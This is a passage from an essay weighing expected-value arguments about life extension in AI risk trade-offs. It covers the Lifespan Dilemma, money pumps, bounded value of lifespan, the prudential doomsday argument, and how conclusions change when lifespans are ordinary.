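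So the defence works fairly well against people who already believe AI may soon surpass us, but it fails against anyone who wants well-supported forecasts and finds both the danger from AI and a cure for ageing too speculative.

### Million-year lives and tiny chances

If the estimate includes a 10% chance of 1,400 years of life, it is hard to see why it should exclude a 0.1% chance of a million years. The chances in the table below are invented. The last column assumes a limit, explained below, on how good a longer life can be.

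| Remaining life | Chance | Expected years, counted in full | Expected value with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 89.9% | 36 | 35 |
| 1,400 years | 10% | 140 | 75 |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 billion years | 0.001% | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Total | | about 11,200 | about 110 |

If the years are counted in full, nearly 90% of the total comes from a one-in-100,000 chance that nobody has a good way to estimate. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million would get a total of about 2,200 years. Bostrom (2003) relied on possibilities of this kind, but his 2026 paper excludes them. He notes that including the more exotic possibilities might make people's expected lifespans infinite with or without superintelligence, which would make comparing the two meaningless.

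*The Lifespan Dilemma*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky based on an argument by Wei Dai, shows how such sums can lead someone to accept almost certain death. In it, you have an 80% chance of living for a number of years written as 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and otherwise you die within the hour. For a penny, a stranger offers to lengthen that life to a number of years with as many zeros as the original life had years, but your chance of survival falls by a millionth of its current level. This looks like a bargain, and so do the free trades that follow. After about 2.3 billion of them, your chance of surviving the hour is one in 10<sup>1000</sup>.

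The stranger then offers to restore the original 80% chance for another penny, and you gladly pay. You now have the same chance you started with and two pence less. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. To avoid it, you have to turn down one of the earlier offers, though each looked as good as the last. Yudkowsky admits that the case confuses him.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a gentler version, described in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper. You have one year to live and can swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. If you keep accepting swaps on the same terms, your expected lifespan grows almost tenfold each time, but after 10,000 swaps your chance of surviving is about one in 22,000. They argue that every theory of how to choose is either reckless, meaning that under it we should sometimes accept almost certain disaster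 for a tiny chance of a big enough prize, or timid, meaning that we should sometimes refuse a tiny risk however big the prize is.

Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge that their argument may look fanatical in this way. They reply that people who don't maximise expected value are open to money pumps. But as the story of the two pence shows, someone who maximises expected value most of the way and then backs out is open to one too.

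Ignoring any chance below, say, one in 10,000 would exclude the billion-year lives, but it would also imply that people shouldn't wear seat belts, because the chance of dying on any single car journey is much smaller than that. It might even rule out safety work, since Lewis estimates that a billion dollars lowers a year's risk of extinction by only one in a million.

Limiting how good a longer life can be seems better to me than ignoring small chances, but it has a price as well. It isn't enough for each extra year to be worth a little less than the last. Yudkowsky points out that his trades still look attractive if value grows only with the logarithm of lifespan, because the logarithm itself becomes enormous. There has to be a ceiling. The last column of the table uses a ceiling equal to 1,000 good years:

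value = 1,000 × (1 − e<sup>−years ÷ 1,000</sup>)

On this scale, a life of 40 years counts as 39 years, a life of 1,400 years counts as 753, and no life counts as more than 1,000. The million-year and billion-year lives together add about one year to the total. The 10% chance of 1,400 years still provides about two thirds of the total.

The drawback of this scale is timidity. Someone who used it and had 10,000 years ahead of them would refuse a one-in-10,000 risk of immediate death in return for a billion years. Bostrom raised a related doubt in 2003, observing that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But he thought that extra years and greater mental powers might not lose their value as quickly as money does. Nobody has lived for 10,000 years, so we can't know from experience where a ceiling should be, or whether there is one.

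A stranger objection, which Gustafsson and Kosonen call the prudential doomsday argument, would also remove the 1,400-year lives. If you are going to live for a very long time, you will spend nearly all of your life much older than you are now, so it would be a surprising coincidence to find yourself this young. Suppose a 34-year-old thinks there is a 10% chance of living to 1,434 and otherwise expects to die at 74. A random moment from the longer life has only about a 5% chance of falling in its first 74 years. Adjusting for this lowers the 10% to about 0.6%, and the mixed baseline from 176 years to 48.

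Bostrom answers that we should treat the present moment as a random sample from everyone's life, not just our own. Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that this works only if we already know how long people live on average, which is what is in dispute. But a more ordinary explanation for the 34-year-old's youth is that nobody has yet developed the treatment, so everyone who might receive it is still at an age that people reach without it. I doubt we can learn much from a person's age about what medicine will achieve.

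Counting a 10% chance of 1,400 years therefore doesn't commit anyone to chasing tiny chances of enormous lifespans. People take 10% chances into account whenever they consider surgery or buy insurance. The estimate is weak because so little evidence supports the 10%.

### Checking the result at ordinary lifespans

The objection that extended lifespans bring speculative future value back in applies only to arguments whose conclusions depend on the extra centuries. We can test this by repeating the calculation with about 40 years per person and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

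Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending and Jones's and Lewis's estimates all pass, because none relies on people living for centuries. Comparisons with other ways of saving lives usually pass too, as the malaria example showed.

The case for building AI quickly is much more likely to fail if extended lifespans are given little value. In *Requiem for the hopes of a pre-AI world*, a reader asks how Bostrom's trade-off looks if we give extreme longevity practically no value, as the reader thinks most people do. In Bostrom's launch-or-never calculation, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to zero if AI would make life neither longer nor better. If AI would make life twice as good but no longer, the limit is 50%. At ordinary lifespans, the case for launching therefore depends entirely on how much better life would become.

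Some conclusions depend on the chance of life extension. Suppose a safety project costs $20,000 per life-year saved if each person has 40 years left, and a government pays up to $10,000. The project fails that test. If each person instead has a 10% chance of living another 1,400 years, the cost falls to about $4,500 and the project passes. It breaks even when people have an average of 80 years left, which requires a chance of about 3%. Telling the government that the project is worthwhile only if the chance is above about 3% is more useful than giving it the $4,500 figure alone.

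An argument that fails at ordinary lifespans may still be right, since medicine may end ageing. But readers should know that the argument depends on that forecast. An honest estimate would include figures both with and without life extension. For cutting the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, these might be 0.4 years per person at ordinary lifespans and 1.8 years assuming a 10% chance of life extension.

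Leaving out the larger figure can also mislead readers. Safety advocates who share MacAskill's worry about making people want AI sooner may be tempted to report only ordinary life-years. Their readers would then see what they could lose in a catastrophe, but not what they might lose by waiting.
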